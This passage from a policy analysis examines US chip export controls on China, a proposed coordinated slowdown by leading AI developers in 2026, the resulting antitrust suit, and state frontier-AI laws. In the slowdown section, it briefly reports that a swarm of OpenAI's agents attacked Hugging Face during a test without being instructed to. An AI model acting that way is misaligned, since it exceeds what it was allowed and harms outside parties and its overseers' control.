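The clearest early action was the stockpiling of components. In 2024 and 2025 Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, built up large stocks of foreign memory and of wafers, the silicon discs that carry the processors, partly by smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that about 430,000 of the 1.5 million AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 will use Samsung memory left over from the end of 2024 or memory smuggled in 2025. Only the legal purchases count as early action, and the estimate doesn't separate them from the smuggled memory.

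The stockpile softened the effect of the controls for about two years. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up what remains in 2026. After that, production will depend on Chinese memory and whatever Huawei can still smuggle in, so the rush should be followed by a slump, as expected when firms act early.

Chinese companies tried something similar in November 2026. They feared that the Huang scandal would lead to tighter rules, so some approached data-centre operators about reserving Nvidia capacity abroad, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Traders in China also began stockpiling restricted chips. The article appeared on 12 November, and the new rule took effect a week later.

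Chinese companies probably gained little by reserving data centre capacity. Data centres that already served them had 90 days to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future chip purchases. American officials can still restrict a rental contract in Malaysia, unlike memory chips already stored in China. A limit that also applies to existing arrangements gives people much less reason to act early, though it upsets businesses that relied on the old rules.

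The controls did not backfire even where Huawei succeeded in stockpiling memory. The company bought it sooner than it otherwise would have, but there is no sign that it obtained more in total than it could have bought in an open market.

### Huawei's output

Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, compared with about 5.9 million from Nvidia, and each Huawei chip is much weaker. Huawei's total computing power will equal that of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. These are Epoch AI's estimates from published specifications, and Huawei probably does worse in practice because its software is less mature.

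The controls hold Huawei back in two ways. Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits, so they fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Huawei also lacks high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects growth in Chinese memory production to shrink Nvidia's advantage in usable memory from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but by then Nvidia should get about nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Multiplied together, these gaps mean that Huawei's computing output would be about 1 percent of Nvidia's in 2028 if it used only Chinese memory.

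Huawei plans to make up for its less advanced factories by stacking layers of processors. Its first AI chip made this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to do the same with denser layers.

### What China would have done anyway

China wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 controls. The government set up a national fund for chipmakers in 2014 and made chips a priority of its "Made in China 2025" plan a year later. Huawei announced its first Ascend AI chips in 2018, so the controls did not create the ambition or the first products.

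The controls changed what Chinese companies bought. According to Epoch AI, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper, when official exports to China paused after the United States restricted Nvidia's H20 chip. Chinese developers still prefer Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Without the controls, many of Huawei's customers would probably have kept buying from Nvidia, whatever their government wanted.

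But the controls also deprived Huawei of suppliers. Its leading chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. If Huawei can sell more chips than it can make, new customers don't increase its output this year, though their money may help pay for factories that open later. Until then, the loss of suppliers probably matters more than the gain in customers.

China's reluctance to import the H200 looks like a response to a commitment problem. Supporters of the sales hoped they would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. But by late 2025 the United States had restricted the H20 and then allowed it again within months, so it could not credibly promise that H200 sales would last. A government that expects another ban has reason to push its companies towards Huawei even while better chips are available. This policy kept a lot of computing power from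 Chinese companies, since the 600,000 chips held in Hong Kong had about two thirds as much as Huawei's entire output for 2026.

### Efficiency and open-weight models

Some critics argue that Chinese engineers learned to do more with fewer resources because of the controls. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a January 2025 Brookings Institution article that claimed the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress for this reason. The article responded to the work of the laboratory DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models became famous for their low training costs.

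*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) points out that DeepSeek trained those models on H800s. The models show what a good team could do with American chips that were only slightly restricted, but they are weak evidence of how well it would have done with no American chips. American laboratories can also copy an efficient training method once it is published and run it on far more chips. For the controls to have accelerated Chinese progress overall, the extra efficiency would have to outweigh the lost computing power.

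More recent Chinese models may depend less on efficient use of limited chips than they seem to. Researchers found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. When the remote-access rule came out, Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said that it "sets everyone back in China". As a Chinese executive, Lau has some reason to exaggerate the damage, but his remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that scarcity helps Chinese developers.

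Chip shortages may also have encouraged Chinese laboratories to release open-weight models. A laboratory with too few chips to serve customers worldwide can publish its weights and let them run the model on their own hardware. But the Chinese government promotes open-source AI abroad for its own reasons, so the shortage is at most part of the explanation. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that chip controls can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained. Such releases give many users access to capable models, including the American laboratories' smaller competitors.

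### How far behind China is

The size of the gap depends heavily on the measure. The last column expresses China's figure as a percentage of the American one.

| Epoch AI's measure | United States | China | China relative to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power received since 2022 | 72% of world total | about 10% | 14% |
| Performance of GPU clusters, May 2025 | about 75% of world total | 15% | 20% |
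| Output of the leading chip designer, 2026 | 23 million H100-equivalents | 880,000 | under 4% |
| AI revenue, six leading Chinese firms against OpenAI and Anthropic | | | about 10% |

The two shares of world computing power cover different things, so they don't show that China's share fell after May 2025. They also can't show the trend before the controls, because Epoch AI's records of who bought AI chips begin in 2022, the year of the first rule, and are weaker for that year than for later ones.

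The gap between Chinese and American models looks much smaller than the gap in chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, although the United States would keep far more and better chips. When the Council on Foreign Relations later argued against H200 sales, it still described a gap that more chips would help Chinese laboratories close. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that cheaper open-weight models often match expensive closed ones within a year. That lag is between open and closed models, so it is only a rough guide to the gap between Chinese and American ones.

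Fogelson and colleagues also explain how models can look nearly equal while one side has much more computing power. Suppose the effective computing power behind a follower's models grows by a factor of a each year and the leader's by a larger factor, b. If P is the score that a given amount of computing power produces and both start from C₀, the gap after t years is

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀).

On a test capped at 100 percent, this gap eventually shrinks to zero because both models approach the maximum. If the score instead grows with the logarithm of computing power, the gap is proportional to t × log(b/a), so it widens every year.

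By one estimate, halving a model's errors takes roughly 90 times as much training computation. If a leader has 90 times as much computation as a follower, its model might make a mistake in 1 percent of steps while the follower's makes one in 2 percent. On a test of single steps they would score 99 and 98 percent, which looks like parity. On a task of 100 steps where any mistake means failure, the leader's model would succeed 37 percent of the time and the follower's 13 percent. A small gap on ordinary tests is therefore weak evidence that the controls have failed.

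### A preserved lead or a rival supply chain

On one reading, the controls preserve an American lead. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than that. Based on Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025, so the requested sales would have more than doubled its computing power.

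Most of the chips that China doesn't get go to other buyers. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the remote-access rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue over the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were already waiting to buy. Many of those customers are probably the American companies that already own most of the world's AI chips.

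Still, the controls can explain only part of the American share. If China had received 20 percent of the world's AI computing power instead of 10, and every other country's share had shrunk by the same proportion, the United States would still have 64 percent.

The controls may instead be building a competitor. Huang has argued for years that giving up the Chinese market harms the United States because Chinese chipmakers will fill it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) argues more generally that export controls work only while the United States dominates key parts of the supply chain, and that other countries may find substitutes over time. If Huawei eventually makes competitive chips in large numbers, the United States will no longer be able to limit Chinese AI, and Huawei could sell to other countries that American rules restrict.

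So far China has not made anything like a preventive bid. It has threatened countermeasures against the November rule but also extended its truce on minerals. Unlike Japan in 1941, which was using up its fuel, China can expect to make more of what it lacks each year.

Until about 2028 the evidence favours the first reading, because even Huawei's roadmap leaves it far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI's forecast can be checked that year. If Huawei's output is still around 1 percent of Nvidia's, the rival supply chain is not yet a serious alternative. If output reaches 10 percent, with mostly Chinese memory, the forecast will have badly underestimated that supply chain. The second reading can't be properly tested before the 2030s, when China may have its own advanced lithography machines.

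If both governments allowed free trade in the H200 and Chinese companies bought from Huawei anyway, American leverage would already be gone. The grey market suggests that many of them would still choose Nvidia.

How much the later years matter depends on how fast AI progresses. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are about advanced AI rather than chips. If recursive self-improvement gave someone a decisive advantage before 2030, a Chinese supply chain that matured in 2035 would come too late to matter. If progress is slower, the United States may have given up long-term leverage for a lead of a few years.

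Investment plans and orders from before and after each rule would be better evidence that the controls had backfired than a strong Huawei in 2035. They could show that factories opened earlier, or that cloud companies gave up Nvidia because they no longer trusted the supply, but Chinese companies and their government hold most of these records. Huawei's strength alone would not prove that the controls had backfired, since China was trying to build such a company anyway.

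## A slowdown agreed among the leading AI developers

The American government uses export controls to restrict Chinese developers. In the autumn of 2026, several leading American developers proposed to restrict themselves as well. Smaller companies objected that a common slowdown would keep the leaders in front, and four customers sued. Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends mostly on who has to stop and on whether the leaders' advantage would otherwise have shrunk.

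### From a staff letter to a six-week delay

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all AI laboratories to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused (Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). In July 2026 senior staff at several of the laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that competition was too strong for any company to slow down alone, and asked governments to support a global effort (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal*, 2026).

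On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test without being told to. Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He did not propose that developers stop training models.

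Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised evaluators the same access. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but thought the details needed work. Later that month, the government and leading companies made a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei said it recommended steps similar to embedding evaluators.

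On 30 November, Anthropic took further steps that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents as a first move towards the laws he wants. The company postponed its next frontier model's pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November until at least January. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Smaller experiments continue, and Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system may become.

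Customers would hardly have noticed a slowdown. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, though it has since paused the general release of further frontier models until it can better detect misuse.

### The charge that a freeze protects the leaders

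David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which the United Arab Emirates backs, estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He told NPR that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model today "is going to dominate the market share". Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, expects a privately coordinated slowdown to protect the few laboratories that already have the most chips, money and customers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, thinks rivals that can no longer compete on quality would have to sell themselves to a leader or close.

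Bellamy and Frosst have an interest in saying so, because they compete with the companies that want to slow down. The leading companies have a commercial interest too, and well before September, critics were accusing them of acting on it. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening officials into writing rules that suited it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Anthropic's leaders were sincere. That may well be right, but a company's proposal can entrench its position even if its leaders are sincere.

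Defenders of a slowdown can reply that rivalry is itself the danger. Felstead cites earlier work by Amanda Askell and others, who describe AI safety as a collective action problem. All developers would be better off if they all took more care, but each expects to lose by taking more care alone. If so, some loss of competition may be worth accepting.

Another reply is that a limit can apply only to the leaders and let followers catch up. This is hard to reconcile with the first reply, because it puts more rivals at the frontier. Anthropic has warned that a slowdown that lets "the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe.

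### What happens to a six-month gap

Suppose a month of ordinary work moves a developer one step forward. A follower like Bellamy's institute is at step 0 and the leader is at step 6. The table shows where each is six months later. In the last row, the leader keeps building better models and using them in its own research, but does not sell them.

| | Leader's best model | Best model the leader sells | Follower's model |
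|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Everyone stops | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Only the leader stops | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| The leader withholds new models | 12 | 6 | 6 |

If everyone stops, the gap stays at six steps, but the follower needs twelve months instead of six to match the leader's present model. A follower with money for ten months would have a competitive product to sell by month six without the freeze, but with the freeze it would run out of money first. The freeze would also save it training costs, so it might last longer than ten months. But Bellamy is right that a freeze keeps the leader ahead for longer.

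Whether the freeze has backfired depends on how the gap would have changed without it. Followers may progress faster than leaders because copying is easier than inventing. If this follower moves 1.25 steps a month, the gap would have shrunk to 4.5 steps in six months, so a freeze that holds it at 6 has increased concentration. But if the leader moves 1.25 steps a month instead, because it has better AI to help with its research, the gap would have grown to 7.5, so the same freeze leaves the leader less dominant than it would have been. If leaders gain more from recursive self-improvement than followers do, then Bellamy's charge is weakest in the situation that worries Amodei.

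The effect also depends on what the freeze forbids. A ban on training anything stronger than today's best model would let the follower continue to step 6 and close the gap. If the freeze instead banned large training runs but allowed small experiments, the gap could widen, because the leader has more researchers and chips for finding improvements. If the leader saved up three steps' worth of improvements during the freeze and the follower saved up one, the gap would be eight steps once both had resumed training and applied them.

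If only the leader stops, a follower six months behind catches up in six months and then overtakes it. If Anthropic's six-week delay stopped all its progress, a six-month lead would shrink to about four and a half months, and a one-month lead would become a two-week deficit. The actual loss is smaller because the company's smaller experiments continue, though Amodei expects them to make up for only part of the delay.

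If the leader keeps developing new models but withholds them, buyers see two equal products. Market shares might suggest healthy competition even though the leader's best model is as far ahead as before. Withholding can even widen the gap, because the leader can do research on the chips that would have served customers, and the follower can no longer write code with the leader's newest model or study how it behaves.

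Suppose the leader starts six steps ahead and, with normal sales, would move 1.25 steps a month while the follower moved 1.1. After six months the gap would be 6.9 steps. If withholding models from sale raises the leader's speed to 1.35 and lowers the follower's to 1, the gap becomes 8.1. The limit would then have backfired by widening a lead that customers can't see, at least until the lost sales left the leader short of money.

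Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. If Anthropic used Mythos in its own research during those months, its lead in research may have shrunk much less than its lead in products.

The 14-day wait is aimed at this internal use, but it is short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calculates that it would delay progress by at most 84 days over six generations of models, assuming for the sake of argument that all progress stops during each wait. In practice, researchers can keep working with the previous model. If a new model makes research 25 percent faster, two weeks without it would set researchers back by 3.5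 days' worth of ordinary research, or 21 days over six generations. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would set them back by 15 to 22.5 days' worth each time.

Neither wait would protect the leaders much, because both apply only to models that advance the frontier. A follower that is still catching up could use its new models immediately, so the gap would narrow slightly with every generation.

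### How quickly a lead passes

Amodei wrote in his November essay that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which is why he called a six-week delay "very substantial". He has an interest in making Anthropic's sacrifice look large, but the dates of recent releases also suggest that leads are short. Anthropic released two models on 9 November, and nine days later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which it says ranks first on an index of coding agents. Google's own claim about one kind of task doesn't show that it had the best model overall.

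When leads are short, the starting date of a freeze matters. Suppose three equally good developers take turns releasing the best model, one every two months, so each leads for two months at a time. If a six-month freeze begins just after one of them releases a model, that company leads for eight months, only because of when the freeze began.

Developers who expected such a freeze would have a reason to release their next model before it began. Google's four releases in the autumn are weak evidence of this kind of early action, because a frontier model takes months to build and Google had probably planned most of the releases before Amodei's first essay. Internal schedules showing that Google brought a release forward after 12 September would be much better evidence.

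The leading AI developers may be able to overtake one another more easily than a new company can join them. Training a frontier model takes many chips, and Epoch AI estimates that a few companies own a growing share of them. A freeze might therefore have little effect on which leading developer ends up ahead, while making it harder for a company like Cohere to join the leaders.

### The customers' lawsuit

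On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies that make them in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the leading developers illegally agreed to progress more slowly than competition would require, and that this makes a subscription worth less. They cite the July letter as evidence that the companies had been talking for months.

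The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself or asking Congress for regulation. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes them as saying that competitors can't "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

The suit relies on the Sherman Act, the law that may have encouraged the merger wave of the 1890s. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing benefits against harms, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. Felstead points out that a coordinated pause has the form of such an agreement, because competitors promise to stop developing and selling products.

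Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. An association of engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would still have to warn it that it could face years in court and damages of three times the customers' losses.

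The more firmly companies commit to a joint pause, the greater the legal risk. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that when a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses work on it, the others pause work on similar models, and all resume once they have dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause. A formal agreement to pause carries the most risk. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still stop another's work. The notices, checks and penalties needed to enforce a pause are also the best evidence that the companies agreed to it.

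The four companies' actions in September look much weaker than that. Their leaders publicly endorsed an essay, and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators, which doesn't limit how many models it trains or sells. The companies kept releasing products through the autumn, so subscribers may struggle to show what they lost. The plaintiffs' case would be much stronger if they found private messages in which the companies agreed on dates or limits.

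In his first essay, Amodei had asked the government to mediate talks between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need an exemption to begin. Existing law offers some protection, but the law firm Holland & Knight warns that it is only partial. The firm's *AI Pacing Agreements* gives the example of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers joint research.

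Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by early October AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", business slang for building a barrier that keeps competitors out, and so made the same charge as Bellamy and Frosst. President Trump had already rejected the calls for regulation.

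The court has so far dealt with procedure. The plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate its case from the other companies' and take it to private arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate its case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision doesn't settle whether the companies made an agreement or whether such an agreement would be illegal.

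### Could a ban on coordination lead to mergers?

A merged AI developer could slow down its own research without making an agreement with a competitor. So if courts forbid coordinated pauses, developers who want to slow down might seem to face the same choice as the manufacturers of the 1890s, between acting alone and merging.

Merging is much harder now because the Clayton Act forbids a company from buying a competitor if the purchase may substantially reduce competition. If two developers each had 20 percent of the use of frontier models, their merger would raise Akimitsu's concentration score for that market from about 1,150 to about 1,950, which is above the official threshold for high concentration. The American antitrust agencies would probably try to block the merger.

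Antitrust law leaves some room for deals that stop short of a merger. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a small developer, and licensed its models without buying the company. Courts may also allow a merger if the target company would otherwise fail and has no other suitable buyer. If a freeze ruined smaller developers, as Bedoya fears, the leaders could perhaps absorb some of them legally.

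Developers also have less reason to merge to bring about a slowdown than the manufacturers had to merge to raise prices. The manufacturers expected to profit from merging, whereas a developer that slows down usually expects to lose money unless its rivals slow down too. OpenAI set an odd precedent in its 2018 charter by promising to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to human-level AI first, and to help it instead. If OpenAI had kept that promise, two frontier developers would have become one in practice without a merger.

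Congress could spare developers this choice by requiring all of them to stop at a certain level of capability. They would then be obeying the law rather than conspiring, and Felstead thinks the antitrust problem would largely disappear. In June 2026 he saw no sign that such a law was close.

### One company acting alone

Antitrust law allows a company to slow down by itself, but Felstead quotes Anthropic's warning that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a way to decide what should happen next.

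In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and dropped its commitment to slow or stop by itself if it could not show that the risks were under control. Nathan Calvin includes the change in a list of criticisms, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

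A company with a six-month lead can pause for five months and still be ahead, so promising to pause only when ahead makes commercial sense. But the promise then doesn't apply when the race is close, which is when the pressure to take risks is probably greatest. If leading developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, few will have enough of a lead for a long pause. Still, Anthropic delayed its next model in November without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

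Outsiders can't easily check even that delay. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when to resume. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement there could have brought legal trouble, so the delay is probably real. The embedded evaluators might eventually confirm such dates, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given them the full access of an employee.

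Some critics want a company to stop even if its rivals continue. Häggström argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, without conditions. The blogger Scott Alexander disagrees. He supports a global pause but thinks the race will probably continue, in which case it matters how much the companies still in it care about safety. Mowshowitz answers in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people who leave the laboratories and raise the alarm have an effect. Who is right depends on whether a public refusal would persuade governments to act before a less careful developer took the lead, and there is little evidence on that so far.

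Financial commitments also make a long pause by one company unlikely. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these run for years, so a developer that stopped training might still have to pay for its chips. It could use the chips to serve customers instead, but only while its older models remained competitive.

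Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore begin with a much less demanding step. They ask each laboratory to publish who has the authority to stop a model, and how long it takes to build a system compared with how long it takes to check one. This would not slow anyone down, but publishing both times would make it harder for a company to hide that it was rushing its checks.

Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older safeguards, such as football referees and the cord that lets any Toyota worker halt the production line, to show that one party can start alone. Almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. But these safeguards lasted, and a rule that one company adopted and its competitors ignored would be unlikely to appear on such a list if it was later forgotten.

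## Laws that bind AI developers above a threshold

A law binds competitors who could ignore one company's voluntary slowdown. Since September 2025, three American states have passed laws for developers of the most capable AI models, and Anthropic's chief executive and two members of Congress have proposed stricter ones. Each law or proposal applies only above a threshold, which may be based on training computation, revenue or capability. The threshold largely determines whether the burden falls on the leaders or on the companies trying to catch them.

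### California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 became law on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes fine-tuning, later training that adapts a finished model, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The developer of a frontier model counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

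Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and protect their model weights. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. When large developers release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments. They must also send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks of using their models internally.

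Smaller companies with a frontier model have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A company without a frontier model has neither duty. The legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that California trusts companies to design their own risk management, while public bodies check their claims. Lawmakers can then use what they learn to write later rules. The state doesn't require official approval before a release.

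New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the final law requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's.

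Illinois followed California's model in SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026, and became the first state to require outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes a yearly audit of each large developer by a firm with no financial interest in that developer. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the requirements for audits and safety frameworks start a year later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

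The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, in its rules on general-purpose models, so it covers more of them. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP today, but that analysts expect about 30 to exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. An amount of computation that only the leaders can afford now may therefore be ordinary in a few years. California's Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year and recommend changes that keep them current with the frontier.

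### Amodei's five principles and a proposed ban

Earlier in 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft, which need a safety check before they carry passengers. It proposed mandatory outside testing for models above a compute threshold. Under the proposal, the government could block a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk in one of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three.

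The principles he published on 30 November extend these powers from the release of a model to its training and internal use. They would apply only to frontier companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
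- Outside evaluators would get nearly the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors work inside banks.
- A much more capable model could not help build its successor for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators could stop the training or release of models above certain levels of capability if safety had not improved to match.

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power, but he has not proposed specific thresholds and would let an agency set them. Capability is closer than computing power to what people fear, since a small, efficient model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. But before training starts, a developer knows how much computation it plans to use, while it may not know what the model can do until testers have examined it. Testers also need judgement to decide whether a model has crossed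 a capability threshold, so they have more influence over the result than someone who adds up operations.

He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that companies would stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed every AI regulation.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. According to Common Dreams, it would also pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal rules were in place.

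If the permanent ban worked, no American company could gain dominance by building superintelligence first. The temporary pause, like a voluntary freeze, would let followers catch up only if it didn't cover the models they are training now.

### What $20 million costs a large and a small developer

Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs every AI developer $20 million a year. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 4 percent of it on compliance, 130 times the share spent by a company with $65 billion (about 0.03 percent).

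The table shows how a revenue threshold of $500 million changes this, assuming that the lighter duties below it cost almost nothing.

| Annual revenue | Cost if every developer pays | Cost with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% of revenue | almost nothing |
| $400 million | 5% | almost nothing |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $65 billion | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The threshold exempts the smallest developers, who would have suffered most. The heaviest burden now falls on companies just above the threshold, which may include the challengers most likely to catch the leaders.

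A company near the threshold could also have a reason to stop growing. If it keeps 20 percent of its revenue as profit, it makes $100 million on revenue of $500 million. Once the duties apply and compliance costs it $20 million, it needs revenue of $600 million to make the same profit. This incentive is stronger in a slow market, but a developer whose revenue doubles every year gets from $500 million to $600 million in about three months, so it would gain little by holding back.

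Actual costs could be much higher or lower than $20 million. The California legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly required them to continue what they were doing. A challenger that crosses the threshold may have to write a framework from scratch. The Illinois audits will probably cost more than the paperwork, but only large developers need them.

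Even an exempt company can lose business because of the law, as small website suppliers did after the GDPR, though few left the market. A hospital that needs an AI model might choose a developer with an audited framework over a smaller one without, although the smaller developer has broken no rule.

### Ways to avoid the rules

A developer might release a model before a law takes effect to avoid its requirements. California requires a company to publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, so a model already on sale needs no report until the developer changes it substantially. Rushing a release before New York's law starts in January 2027 would gain a developer little, because California already requires the same report. The developer would also still face the Illinois audits, which apply to the company every year.

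A law that permanently exempted existing models would give developers a much better reason to hurry. Those with a model nearly ready, likely the leaders, would benefit most. The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days could also cause a rush, because if Congress debated it for a year, a developer could try to finish its next model early and use it in research before the wait became compulsory.

Staying under a compute threshold becomes easier as training methods improve. If training a model takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today and a new method cuts that by two-thirds, a developer can train an equally capable model with about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, and the American laws no longer cover it. The safety rule then fails, but concentration may decrease because the same method lets more companies build such a model.

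If developers were deliberately limiting training compute to avoid the threshold, their models should cluster just below it. For example, twelve models between 8 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations and only three between 10²⁶ and 1.2 × 10²⁶ would be suspicious. The revenue threshold is harder to evade by splitting up a company, because California counts affiliates' revenue together.

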